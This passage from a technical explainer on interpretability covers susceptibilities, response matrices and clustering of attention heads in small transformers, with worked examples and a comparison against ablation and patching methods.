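Heads 1 and 2 therefore matter only for P, and heads 3 and 4 only for Q. The average loss is $L = (v_1^2 + v_2^2 + v_3^2 + v_4^2)/4$. We set $n\beta = 10$ and leave out the pull towards the trained weights ($\gamma = 0$).

To find the susceptibilities of head 1, vary $v_1$ and keep the other three deviations at zero:

1. The local posterior is proportional to $e^{-10 v_1^2/4} = e^{-2.5 v_1^2}$, a Gaussian with variance 0.2.
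2. The component observable is $\phi = v_1^2/4$. On P, the loss relative to the average is $\ell_P - L = v_1^2/2 - v_1^2/4 = v_1^2/4$. On Q, it is $0 - v_1^2/4 = -v_1^2/4$.
3. For a Gaussian centred on zero, the variance of the square is twice the square of the variance, so the variance of $v_1^2$ is $2 \times 0.2^2 = 0.08$.
4. The covariance of $\phi$ with $\ell_P - L$ is $0.08/16 = 0.005$, and with $\ell_Q - L$ it is $-0.005$. The susceptibilities have the opposite signs.

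The same calculation for the other heads gives:

| Head sampled | Susceptibility to P | Susceptibility to Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| 2 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| 3 | +0.005 | −0.005 |
| 4 | +0.005 | −0.005 |

We can check the identity in this network by changing the data directly. Mixing in a share $h$ of P raises its frequency from 1/2 to $(1+h)/2$. When only $v_1$ varies, the loss becomes $(1+h)v_1^2/4$, the variance of $v_1$ falls to $0.2/(1+h)$, and the average of $\phi$ becomes $0.05/(1+h)$. The derivative at $h = 0$ is −0.05, and dividing by $n\beta = 10$ gives −0.005, as before.

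A table like this, with a row for each component and a column for each token or dataset, is called a *response matrix*. Heads 1 and 2 have identical rows, although the calculation never varied them together. In a real network, with many heads and thousands of tokens, researchers use principal component analysis or clustering to find groups of heads with similar rows. Identical rows mean only that two heads respond to the same data patterns. Heads 1 and 2, for example, contribute to P separately, and neither uses the other's output.

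Baker and colleagues also describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the refined local learning coefficient, but the example shows that the comparison is loose. The coefficient of head 1 on the mixture is $10 \times (1+h)/4 \times 0.2/(1+h) = 0.5$ for every $h$, so its rate of change is zero. The susceptibility is nonzero because it always measures the damage on the original text, while the coefficient measures it on the mixture.

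### What the sign means

Baker and colleagues interpret a negative susceptibility as a sign that the head supports the continuation (*expression*), and a positive one as a sign that the head opposes it (*suppression*). If changes to a head that raise the overall loss also raise the loss on a token, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative, and the head was presumably helping to predict that token. If changes that raise the overall loss make the token more probable, the head was presumably lowering its probability, perhaps by promoting a different continuation.

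The formula compares each token with the average, though, which complicates the second case. In the example, head 1 has a susceptibility of +0.005 to Q, but it doesn't oppose Q. It has no effect on Q at all. Without subtracting $L$, the values would be

$$-\text{Cov}(\phi, \ell_P) = -0.01, \qquad -\text{Cov}(\phi, \ell_Q) = 0$$

The subtraction adds $\text{Cov}(\phi, L) = 0.005$ to both values. A positive susceptibility can therefore mean that a head makes a token harder to predict, has no effect on predicting it, or helps predict it less than it helps predict most tokens.

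Before analysing their data, Baker and colleagues subtract each head's mean over all tokens. They expect this to remove the part that depends only on the head, but it doesn't restore a true zero. In the example, the mean of −0.01 and 0 is −0.005, and subtracting it gives −0.005 and +0.005 again. To show opposition, one would have to check that $-\text{Cov}(\phi_C, \ell_{xy})$ is positive by itself.

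### The estimator and its settings

For a real network, the covariance has to be estimated from samples. The component observable is zero unless all the other weights have their trained values, so samples in which all the weights vary can't be used for it. Baker and colleagues therefore run two kinds of chain. A restricted chain changes only the head's weights and gives samples $w_t$. A full chain changes all the weights and gives samples $w'_s$. Their estimate is

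$$\hat\chi_{xy} = -\frac{1}{r}\sum_{t=1}^{r} \phi_t\,\big[\ell_{xy}(w_t) - L_n(w_t)\big] + \Big(\frac{1}{r}\sum_{t=1}^{r}\phi_t\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{r}\sum_{s=1}^{r}\big[\ell_{xy}(w'_s) - L_n(w'_s)\big]\Big)$$

with $\phi_t = L_n(w_t) - L_n(w^*)$. The last average uses the full chain because it comes from differentiating the normalising factor $Z_h$, which is an integral over all the weights.

In the four-head example, this changes the estimate for head 1 and pattern P from −0.005 to −0.0075. The first term is minus the average of $v_1^4/16$. The average of $v_1^4$ is $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so the term is −0.0075. The second term is zero because the losses on P and Q rise equally on average when all four weights vary, which makes the average of $\ell_P - L$ zero. All the other entries in the table also grow to 0.0075 in size and keep their signs.

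In general, the two versions can differ by more than a constant factor. The estimate equals minus the covariance within the restricted chain, plus

$$\langle\phi\rangle_{\text{head}}\,\big(\langle \ell_{xy} - L\rangle_{\text{all}} - \langle \ell_{xy} - L\rangle_{\text{head}}\big)$$

where the subscripts show whether the average is over changes to one head or to all the weights. Suppose a token is fragile, in that disturbing the whole network raises its loss much more than average. The added term then pushes its susceptibility upwards for every head, even for heads that have nothing to do with it. Some of what the heads have in common in a response matrix could come from this term.

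Elliott and Murfet point out that the estimator also omits a factor in the exact susceptibility for how probable it is, under the full posterior, that all the other weights have their trained values. This factor differs between heads but not between tokens, so dividing each head's values by their standard deviation removes its effect. Without this step, comparing the sizes of two heads' susceptibilities means little. The sizes for two datasets aren't directly comparable either, because a dataset that differs more from the training text tends to produce a larger response.

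Baker and colleagues took most of their SGLD settings from Wang and colleagues:

| Setting | Whole datasets | Single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the loss, $n\beta$ | 30 | 30 |
| Pull towards the trained weights, $\gamma$ | 300 | 300 |
| Step size, $\epsilon$ | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Texts per batch | 64 | 16 |
| Chains | 4 | 4 |
| Samples per chain | 200 | 100 |

With these settings, the pull towards the trained weights is strong. If moving a weight by $v$ raises the loss by $kv^2/2$, the weight's variance is about $1/(30k + 300)$, so the loss constrains it more than the pull does only when $k > 10$. The weight contributes $k/(2k + 20)$ to the refined local learning coefficient, which is 0.25 for $k = 10$ and about 0.05 for $k = 1$. Without the pull, it would contribute 1/2. In practice, the coefficient therefore depends on how steep the loss is as well as on how many directions it constrains.

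### What the method assumes

The identity holds whatever weights the local posterior is centred on, but its interpretation depends on the trained weights being at a local minimum of the loss. Otherwise some nearby weights have a lower loss, and the chain may drift towards them instead of fluctuating around the starting point. The observable would then reflect both damage to the head and further training. Trained networks are rarely exactly at a minimum, and checkpoints from the middle of training are even less likely to be.

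The minimum for the training text may also not be a minimum for $q'$, so Baker and colleagues compared the training text with a mixture containing 10% of $q'$ rather than with $q'$ itself. But the loss on the mixture differs from the original loss by exactly a tenth of $\Delta L$, so this step only makes the covariance ten times smaller. Accordingly, the line relating the per-token averages to the dataset values in their comparison had a slope of 9.8, close to the 10 they expected.

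A second assumption is that the change in the data is small, because a derivative describes only the first-order response. In the four-head example, the average damage for head 1 is 0.05 on the original text. For a mixture with $h = 0.1$, the first-order prediction is 0.045 and the true value is 0.0455. If all the text follows P ($h = 1$), the prediction is 0 and the true value is 0.025. The response also describes only how the distribution of weights around the existing network would change, and a network trained from scratch on different data could end up in a different region of weight space.

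The third assumption, that the sampling is adequate, is the hardest to check. Successive SGLD samples are similar, and Baker and colleagues say that averaging over several chains only partly solves this. They consider sampling quality the main limitation of their method, and they say the effect of its settings is poorly understood. Elliott and Murfet cite a proof that estimates from a finite sample of text converge to the susceptibilities for the full distribution as $n\beta$ grows and $\beta$ shrinks. The proof concerns exact averages over the posterior, so it doesn't guarantee that a few hundred SGLD samples with $n\beta = 30$ are enough.

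### Relation to influence functions

Statisticians have long used *influence functions* to estimate how a fitted model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The classical formula for the effect of example $i$ on a quantity $\phi$ is

$$\text{IF}(i, \phi) = -\nabla\phi(w^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(w^*)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on that example and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The formula describes how the minimum moves when the loss changes. It fails for most neural networks because there are directions in which the weights can change without affecting the loss, which means that $H$ has no inverse. The usual remedy, called damping, adds a constant to the diagonal of $H$.

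Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single minimum with the local posterior. The *Bayesian influence function* is

$$\text{BIF}(i, \phi) = -\text{Cov}(\ell_i, \phi)$$

They usually take $\phi$ to be the loss on another example. The identity is the same as for susceptibilities, but with a loss in place of the component observable, so it relates pieces of data to each other rather than to components. In the four-head example, with all the weights free to vary, the influence of P on itself is −0.04 and its influence on Q is zero, so giving P more weight would lower the expected loss on P and leave the expected loss on Q unchanged.

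Kreer and colleagues show that the damped classical formula is the leading term of the Bayesian one, with $\gamma$ as the damping constant. For a single component, however, this leading term is zero, because the component observable is at its minimum at the trained weights and so has zero gradient there. The susceptibility measures a smaller effect, of order $1/(n\beta)^2$. For head 1 and pattern P, its value is exactly $-1/(2 \times 10^2) = -0.005$.

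Elliott and Murfet split this smaller effect into two parts, one that depends on the curvature of the loss and one that depends on its third derivatives. They argue that the curvature part contains no information about structure, so the structured susceptibilities in Baker and colleagues' network are direct evidence of non-zero third derivatives. The four-head example is a counterexample, because its losses are exactly quadratic and all their third derivatives are zero, yet its response matrix separates the heads into the right two groups. Elliott and Murfet's argument was about an observable that lets all the weights vary. In that case the curvature parts from the four heads do cancel, but they don't when each head varies alone.

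Influence functions also let researchers test the covariance identity against real retraining. Kreer and colleagues trained a small image classifier, ResNet-9, on many random subsets of a dataset and measured how well influence estimates predicted each trained model's losses on a fixed set of test images. Their method did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation of the classical formula. It was slightly worse when the subsets came from a large pool of images, though within the margin of error, and slightly better when they came from a small one. It consistently outperformed two simpler methods. When they fine-tuned a small language model, Pythia-14M, their method did worse than EK-FAC. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling in language models.

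In the larger Pythia-2.8B, they measured how the losses on individual pairs of tokens correlated. The strongest correlations were between tokens with related meanings, such as "She" and the French "elle", or "3" and "three". They sampled only the attention weights in these runs, so the shared rises and falls in loss came from changes to the attention heads.

The retraining tests support using covariances to predict how changing the data affects losses, but they don't test whether a head's susceptibility predicts how that head would develop on different data. Researchers can test this more directly by inverting the relation to choose data that should strengthen or weaken a component, then training on that data.

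## Reading cooperating components from the pattern of errors

A response matrix for 16 heads and a few hundred thousand tokens has millions of entries, so researchers look for a few patterns that explain most of its variation. They treat heads that share a pattern as candidates for the same circuit.

### From a matrix to groups of heads

The standard method is principal component analysis. (Its "principal components" are patterns in a table of numbers, not parts of a network.) It has three steps:

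1. Standardise each head's responses by subtracting their mean over all tokens and dividing by their standard deviation. Otherwise heads with large responses would dominate.
2. Split the matrix into a sum of products. If $X_{ij}$ is the standardised response of head $j$ to token $i$, then $X_{ij} = \sum_k s_{ik}\,a_{jk}$. Principal component $k$ gives each token a *score* $s_{ik}$ and each head a *loading* $a_{jk}$. The first principal component explains as much of the variance as one such product can, the second explains as much as possible of the rest, and so on.
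3. Interpret each principal component. The tokens with the most extreme scores suggest a data pattern, and the heads whose loadings have the same sign form the group that goes with it.

In the four-head network from the previous section, heads 1 and 2 matter only for pattern P, and heads 3 and 4 only for pattern Q. With equal numbers of P and Q tokens, each head's responses have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.005, so standardising turns them all into 1 or −1:

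| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token in P | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Token in Q | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Loading | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | |

A single principal component reproduces the whole table. For example, head 3's response to P is $-2 \times -0.5 = 1$. The scores separate P from Q, and the loadings separate heads 1 and 2 from heads 3 and 4. Reversing the signs of all the scores and loadings would give the same table, so the signs are meaningful only relative to one another.

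In real matrices the heads also have a lot in common. Suppose we add 10 to every head's entry on half the tokens of each pattern and subtract 10 on the other half. The first principal component then has equal loadings on all four heads and explains 100/101, or 99.0%, of the variance. The second has the loadings in the table and explains 1.0%. That 1% contains all the information about which heads belong together, so a principal component that explains little variance can still be important, though it is easier to confuse with noise.

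### Recovering a known layout

Elliott and Murfet illustrate the approach with another version of their simulated magnet, whose structure they know because they built it. A wall across the right half of the grid creates three regions. Region A is the left half and is open to the other two. Regions B (top right) and C (bottom right) lie on opposite sides of the wall, so no spin in B is next to a spin in C. They picked two probe spins in each region and measured each probe's covariance with the total spin of every region, using 20,000 simulated states. The approximate values were:

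| Probe | With region A | With region B | With region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A, upper half | 25 to 41 | 15 | 3 |
| In A, lower half | 25 to 41 | 4 | 13 |
| In B (two probes) | 11 to 16 | 25 to 41 | 0 to 1 |
| In C (two probes) | 11 to 16 | 0 to 1 | 25 to 41 |

A reader could infer from these numbers alone that something separates B from C, that A borders both, and that one of the probes in A is closer to B. But the columns are totals over regions that Elliott and Murfet had already marked out, so the experiment shows that covariances reflect a known layout but doesn't show that they would reveal an unknown one.

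The magnet is also an easier case than a neural network because its probes are parts of the magnet, so a large entry means that two parts influence each other. In a network, the probes are tokens, and no entry compares one head with another.

Elliott and Murfet also cite a mathematical result about noisy Turing machines, idealised computers that sometimes make errors. If such a machine has a controller and two subroutines for different kinds of symbol, the off-diagonal blocks of its response matrix have rank at most two, so the sum of two products of scores and loadings reproduces each block exactly. Here too, the division into parts is known in advance.

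### The induction circuit in a small transformer

Baker and colleagues applied the method to the two-layer transformer from the previous section, whose induction heads were already known. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each dataset and analysed each layer separately. To interpret a principal component, they took the tokens with the most extreme scores and counted how many matched each of six data patterns. These were the beginnings, middles and ends of words, spacing, closing brackets, and the *induction pattern*, a repeated pair of tokens in which the second follows the first at most 5% of the time in general.

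| Principal component | Variance, layer 0 | Variance, layer 1 | Tokens | Heads with positive loadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word ends, induction patterns and closing brackets against word beginnings and spaces | All, about equally |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word ends against induction patterns | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 1.6, 1.7 |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets against a mixture | 0.7, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 and one other |

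Baker and colleagues take the first principal component as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words. They also interpret positive responses to induction patterns as suppression. But all the heads tend to respond this way, and it would be odd if nearly every head suppressed continuations that the network has learned to predict.

Another possible explanation is the extra term in their estimator, which raises every head's response to fragile tokens and so could produce a uniform principal component by itself. Word ends, repeated phrases and closing brackets are probably fragile in this sense, because the context makes them predictable and their loss can rise a lot. Baker and colleagues don't separate the term's contribution from the rest.

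The second principal component is the main result. In layer 0, it has positive loadings on heads 0.1 and 0.4, which attend to the previous token, and on head 0.5, which attends to the current one. In layer 1, it has positive loadings on the two induction heads, 1.6 and 1.7. All the other heads have negative loadings. There are 127 ways to divide a layer's eight heads into two groups, so a match with the known roles in both layers is unlikely to be a coincidence. Baker and colleagues found the same correspondence in three more models, trained from different random starting weights, in which other heads had taken on these roles:

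| Training run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.6, 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1, 1.3 |

The match depends on counting the current-token head as part of the induction circuit, although the idealised circuit contains only previous-token and induction heads. The analysis also treats each layer separately, so the only link between the layer 0 and layer 1 groups is that both separate the same kinds of tokens.

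*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) put all 16 heads of the same model into one matrix. The loadings on the second principal component were then mostly positive in layer 0 and negative in layer 1. The circuit's heads still stood out within their own layers, but grouping heads by sign would have separated the layers instead of isolating the circuit.

The second principal component also gives only a relative result. After allowing for what all heads share, the circuit's heads respond more negatively to induction patterns than the other heads do, but their responses aren't necessarily negative. In patent texts, for example, even induction head 1.6 responded more positively to induction patterns than to tokens in general.

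Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for a bracket-matching group is less clear than for the induction circuit. Five heads have positive loadings, and ablation had already linked three of them (heads 0.7, 1.3 and 1.5) to closing brackets. Head 1.4 seems to specialise in verb phrases and in patterns such as the slashes of a web address, which they suggest are brackets in a loose sense.

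The variance shares support this caution. In each layer, the second principal component explains about three times as much variance as the average of the seven after it. The third explains only about one and a half times as much as the average of the six after it, so it hardly stands out from the components that nobody has interpreted.

Baker and colleagues checked whether such small effects are stable by repeating the analysis on ten different samples of tokens, and the results barely changed. This rules out an accident of token selection but doesn't test whether new SGLD runs would give the same responses. The agreement across the four models is better evidence of that, since each model needed its own sampling. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, points out that work on susceptibilities doesn't address whether the response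 is reproducible. Truong means the response of a network that actually continues training, which can vary from one continuation to the next.

Baker and colleagues also analysed responses to whole datasets at many stages of training. The first three principal components explained 85.78%, 10.76% and 1.63% of the variance. The second component again separated the heads in layer 1 that memorise phrases from the induction heads, but only head 0.1 had a strong positive loading on it. The induction heads loaded strongly on the third, with the opposite sign to head 0.5. This analysis supports the distinction within layer 1, but it doesn't group the five heads of the circuit together.

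### How the groups appear during training

Wang and colleagues followed the combined matrix through 49,900 steps of training. At step 900, the first principal component explained 98.81% of the variance, so the heads' responses differed very little. By the end, its share had fallen to 95.19%.

Most of the change for induction patterns came between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when earlier measurements of attention show the induction heads developing. The second principal component's share of the variance among induction tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. The timing supports the link between this principal component and the circuit. The signs of the responses are harder to explain. In both layers, the average response to induction patterns started slightly negative and increased as the circuit formed. If a negative response meant that a head supports a continuation, one might expect the induction heads'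 responses to become more negative instead.

They also drew maps with UMAP, a method that places tokens with similar responses close together. One group of tokens stuck out from the main body like a fin. These were spaces that followed other spaces, as in indented code, and those further out along the fin had more spaces before them. This suggests that the network counts spaces, a behaviour that nobody had looked for in this model.

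This group isn't visible in the first three principal components, and Wang and colleagues couldn't trace it to a few heads or explain how the counting works. UMAP can distort distances and create false groups, so they considered only features that appeared across a wide range of UMAP settings. The fin appeared in all four training runs. It may depend on the tokeniser, which often makes a single space a separate token.

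### Why similar explanations give similar responses

Finding groups of heads this way assumes that tokens with something in common produce similar responses. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) derives this assumption from the statistics of the text. It arranges next-token probabilities in a matrix, with a row for each context and a column for each token. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into *modes*, each pairing a pattern over contexts with a pattern over next tokens.

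In one of their examples, a sentence has just ended, and either a capitalised word or a new line comes next. With made-up probabilities for three contexts, the rows are:

| Context | Capitalised word | New line | Row as a sum of modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.3 × (1, −1) |
| List | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 × (1, 1) − 0.3 × (1, −1) |
| Email | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × (1, 1) |

The first mode weights both continuations equally, and the second contrasts them. Novels and lists depend on the contrast in opposite directions, while emails don't depend on it.

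Let $\chi_{xy}$ be the list of all heads' responses to token $y$ after context $x$. Gordon and colleagues show that

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi$$

The *propensity* $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ depends only on the text and measures how strongly the context follows context pattern $\alpha$ and the token follows token pattern $\beta$. The list $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the network's response to that pair of patterns, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant that makes the average response zero. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, they have similar propensities, and the network responds to them similarly. If the network hasn't learned a pair of patterns, its response to that pair is close to zero, so it still responds similarly to tokens that differ only in their propensity for that pair.

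The formula follows from the linearity of covariances and would hold for any complete set of patterns, so it doesn't show that a network is organised around modes. Two different tokens in context never have identical propensities, so the argument requires them to agree on the strong modes and the network to respond very little to the weak modes where they differ. Tokens with unrelated explanations can also get similar responses by accident, because each token has only one response per head and there are far fewer heads than modes. Computing the modes would require the true probability of every continuation, so researchers can only infer them from groups of tokens.

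### Hundreds of clusters in Pythia-14M

Principal components worked in the small transformer partly because its patterns were few and simple, and Baker and colleagues don't expect them to be enough for larger models. Gordon and colleagues instead grouped tokens directly. They sampled 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of The Pile, and computed the responses of every head in the 14-million-parameter model Pythia-14M. They then subtracted each token's mean response over heads to remove the uniform principal component, which would otherwise determine which tokens count as similar.

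They linked each token to those with the most similar responses and searched for sets with a low *conductance*, roughly the share of a set's links that lead outside it. A random set has a conductance near 1, and an isolated one near 0. They then removed the tokens they had found and repeated the search.

This gave 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of the same token. Asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for italics are in different clusters, as are opening and closing quotation marks. Other clusters combine different tokens with the same function, such as the variable names that follow a multiplication sign, or "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the labels, and the researchers checked them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that described more than 90% of their tokens.

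Because the search didn't use a list of patterns, it partly answers an objection to the earlier work. Baker and colleagues had only six named patterns, so they could describe a principal component only in those terms, even if something else explained it better. In Pythia-14M, the researchers clustered the tokens first and described the clusters afterwards, although they still chose the settings that determine the boundaries between clusters.

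As a check, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with the features of a sparse autoencoder. A cluster matched a feature if the feature was unusually active on the cluster's tokens but not on those of other randomly chosen clusters. By this test, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match. The autoencoder's features came from a different model, Pythia-70M, so the matches show that the two methods detect similar regularities in text, but not that they detect the same mechanism. Gordon and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the percentage, because several features can be active on a token that belongs to only one cluster.

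They also tested the clusters in larger models, using responses computed from Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The same sets of tokens still had a conductance well below 1, but a search for new clusters in the larger models found only 241 to 358. The method runs at this scale but seems to resolve less detail, possibly because sampling is noisier in larger models, distances are less informative with more heads, or a token reflects more modes at once.

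### Shared response without composition

The clusters are groups of tokens. Identifying a circuit from them also requires inferring that heads responding to the same tokens work together. This inference can be wrong: heads 1 and 2 of the four-head network respond to the same tokens but work in parallel.

A small change to that network makes them work in sequence. Suppose head 1 multiplies a signal by $1 + v_1$, head 2 multiplies the result by $1 + v_2$, and the loss on P is

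$$\ell_P = \frac{\big[(1+v_1)(1+v_2) - 1\big]^2}{2}$$

The loss is $v_1^2/2$ if only head 1's weight varies and $v_2^2/2$ if only head 2's weight varies, as in the original network. The two networks therefore have the same susceptibilities, although the heads work in parallel in one and in sequence in the other. The term that the estimator adds depends on how the heads are combined, but it changes the responses of all four heads equally, so it doesn't connect these two in particular.

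The response matrix can't distinguish the two networks because each experiment in it involves only one head, as in single patching. Changing both weights together reveals the difference. If each weight moves by 0.1, the loss on P rises by 0.010 when the heads work in parallel and by 0.022 when they work in sequence. Sampling the weights of both heads in one SGLD chain would also help. The refined local learning coefficient of the pair is about 1 in parallel, because the loss constrains each weight separately, and about 1/2 in sequence, because the loss constrains only their product.

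In Baker and colleagues' model, the second principal component correctly identified the members of the circuit, but the evidence that the previous-token heads feed into the induction heads came from earlier studies. Those studies had measured how strongly the induction heads' keys depend on the previous-token heads' outputs.

Gordon and colleagues found separate clusters for successive parts of an HTML tag. Predicting the closing tag requires knowing which tag opened, so they suggest that these clusters correspond to interacting structures in the model. But this dependence is in the text, and a single group of heads could handle the whole sequence.

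Wang and colleagues more modestly describe their approach as complementary to circuit analysis. They compare it to genetics, where biologists group genes whose activity rises and falls together. They count any coherent pattern of responses as structure, even one that involves every head, and propose using these patterns to choose targets for circuit analysis. Path patching or joint patching could then test which heads in a group use each other's output.

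## Comparing the methods on the same attention heads

The two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters is the best model for comparing ablation with susceptibilities, because researchers have examined all 16 of its heads with both methods. The ablation results come from Wang and colleagues, who introduced the refined local learning coefficient. They mean-ablated one head at a time and took the 1,000 tokens, from 100,000 training samples, whose loss rose most. A program then sorted these tokens into induction patterns, brackets, phrases with gaps and phrases without gaps. They labelled each head with the category that contained the most of its tokens, even if that was well under half of them. Heads that have memorised common phrases are called *multigram heads*.

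Wang and colleagues had already picked out the previous-token, current-token and induction heads by where they attend, so ablation only supplemented those labels. The real comparison with ablation is in the last two rows:

| Role | Heads | Main evidence | Susceptibility analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 0.1, 0.4 | Attention | Agrees (induction circuit) |
| Current token | 0.5 | Attention | Agrees (induction circuit) |
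| Induction | 1.6, 1.7 | Attention, supported by ablation | Agrees (induction circuit) |
| Bracket matching | 0.7, 1.3, 1.5 | Ablation | Puts them in a group of five with 1.4 and one other head |
| Other multigram | 0.0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 | Ablation | Separates them from the induction circuit; 1.4 is unclear |

Five heads drawn at random from 16 would include all three bracket heads about once in 56 draws, so the overlap in the fourth row is probably not due to chance. But the three heads differ in how well they fit the "bracket" label. For head 1.5, 98% of the most affected tokens were brackets, quotation marks and similar symbols. For head 1.3, 43% were, and most of those were "brackets" only in a broad sense, such as "neither" followed by "nor", or "Why" followed by a question mark. For head 0.7, only 23% were, although inspection showed that many of the remaining tokens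 were brackets the program had missed. The principal component that groups these heads responds to literal closing brackets, which fits 1.5 and 0.7 better than 1.3.

The methods disagree most clearly on head 1.4, which ablation links mainly to phrases with gaps, such as "prevent ... from". Some of these phrases loosely resemble brackets, which could explain why the head is in the group, but Baker and colleagues allow that it may be there because of other kinds of token.

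### Token by token, almost no correlation

A stricter test compares the two methods on single tokens. If a head helps to predict a token, ablating the head should raise the loss on that token, and its susceptibility there should be negative. The two measures should therefore be negatively correlated. Baker and colleagues found a negligible correlation between per-token susceptibilities and the change in loss under zero ablation.

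The test covered only heads 0.0 and 1.2, on computer code and mathematics problems. Both are ordinary multigram heads, so it left out the induction and bracket heads, on which the methods agree best. In one example from another head, 1.4, the susceptibilities are visibly positive on repeated phrases in a legal text, while the ablation effects show no such pattern.

Baker and colleagues also checked whether a head's susceptibility was related to its direct effect on the logits. Multiplying a head's output matrix by the network's last matrix shows how much each of the head's internal dimensions adds to every token's logit. They averaged these amounts over the head's dimensions and compared the average for each token with the head's mean susceptibility on that token. The relation was very weak in all 16 heads, and its direction varied from head to head.

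But this test could hardly have succeeded, because the average is a poor measure of what the head does. Reversing the sign of all the weights into and out of one dimension leaves the head's output unchanged but reverses that dimension's contribution to the average. A fairer test would use the head's actual direct effect each time a token occurs.

### New information, noise or a shared factor

Baker and colleagues take the low correlation between susceptibilities and ablation effects as a sign that susceptibilities aren't redundant. Random numbers would also correlate poorly with ablation effects, so their interpretation needs other support.

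Sampling noise wouldn't explain two patterns in the susceptibilities. In posts from Hacker News, a technology forum, induction head 1.7's susceptibilities on the slash fall into two distinct ranges, positive in web addresses and negative where the slash means "or", as in "saving/committing". The same kinds of head also stand out in four separate training runs.

A third explanation fits the numbers better than either of the first two. Most of the variation in the response matrix is common to all the heads in a layer, while an ablation effect belongs to one head. Split a head's susceptibilities into a shared part, with a share $v$ of the variance, and an uncorrelated part $r$ of its own. If the shared part has nothing to do with the ablation effect $a$, then

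$$\text{corr}(\chi, a) = \sqrt{1-v}\;\,\text{corr}(r, a)$$

The shared part is roughly the first principal component, so $v$ is about 0.953 in layer 0 and 0.991 in layer 1. Even if each head's own part matched its ablation effects perfectly, the correlation for a typical head would be only about 0.22 in magnitude in layer 0 and 0.09 in layer 1. The methods could therefore agree closely on what distinguishes the heads and still show a negligible correlation. Testing whether they agree would require removing the shared part before comparing them.

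Measures based on nearby weights do agree with ablation when summed over ordinary text. Wang and colleagues ranked the heads by their refined local learning coefficients and by the damage from resample ablation, and the two rankings were very close at the end of training. However, ablation showed more clearly that head 0.0 behaved unusually for much of training, when it attended mostly to spaces, while the coefficient better distinguished heads 0.5 and 1.6 from the rest.

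Susceptibilities seem to contain real signal, but it is still unclear whether they contain anything that ablation would miss. One control would be to build the same matrix from ablation, where each entry is the change in one token's loss when one head is mean-ablated, and run the same principal component analysis on it. If the induction circuit stood out there too, the sampling would have added little.

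### What each method needs and supports

| | Ablation | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Susceptibilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt pairs | None | Clean and corrupted | Clean and corrupted | None |
| Range of text | One task or ordinary text | Usually one task | Usually one task | The whole training distribution |
| Size of change | Large | Large, but limited to what differs between the prompts | Infinitesimal, extrapolated to a full swap | Infinitesimal in the data, estimated from random weight changes |
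| What it measures | Causal effect in a run | Causal effect in a run | Estimate of that causal effect | Covariance of losses over nearby weights |
| Can self-repair hide a component? | Yes | Yes, especially when breaking a clean run | Less often, though opposing effects can cancel | Yes, if other heads can fully replace it |
| Large model tried | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Pythia-12B | Pythia-1.4B for heads |

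The fourth row matters most for locating a circuit. Ablation and patching support the claim that changing this head changed this output. A susceptibility supports a claim about how the head's expected loss would respond if the data changed, and inferring from that what the head does on a given prompt requires a further argument.

The entry on self-repair may be surprising, since small weight changes seem gentler than removing a head. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give an example that shows the problem. Suppose two components have strengths $a$ and $b$, both trained to 1, and the output is

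$$f = a + b - ab$$

With $b = 1$, the output is 1 whatever $a$ is. Ablating either component alone doesn't change the output, but ablating both reduces it to 0. The loss stays constant along an SGLD chain that varies only $a$, so the first component's susceptibility is zero for every token. Sampling $a$ and $b$ together would reveal both components.

Ji and colleagues found something similar in Pythia-1B, on artificial strings of nested brackets. The eight heads in its first layer are redundant, and ablating them together does far more damage than ablating each one separately does in total. For each head, the team measured how quickly the model's predictions change when the head's weights move in random directions. From one training checkpoint to the next, the sum of these values rose and fell with the sum of the separate ablation effects (correlation 0.71), but not with the effect of ablating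 all eight together (0.03).

### What the methods cost

Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost of computing susceptibilities for one checkpoint grows as

$$m\,C\,(T + kF)$$

Here $m$ is the number of components, $C$ the number of SGLD samples per component (on the order of 100), $T$ the compute for one training step, $k$ the number of datasets and $F$ the compute for a forward pass. Each component needs its own chain. Each sample takes one training step to produce and one forward pass on every dataset to record the losses.

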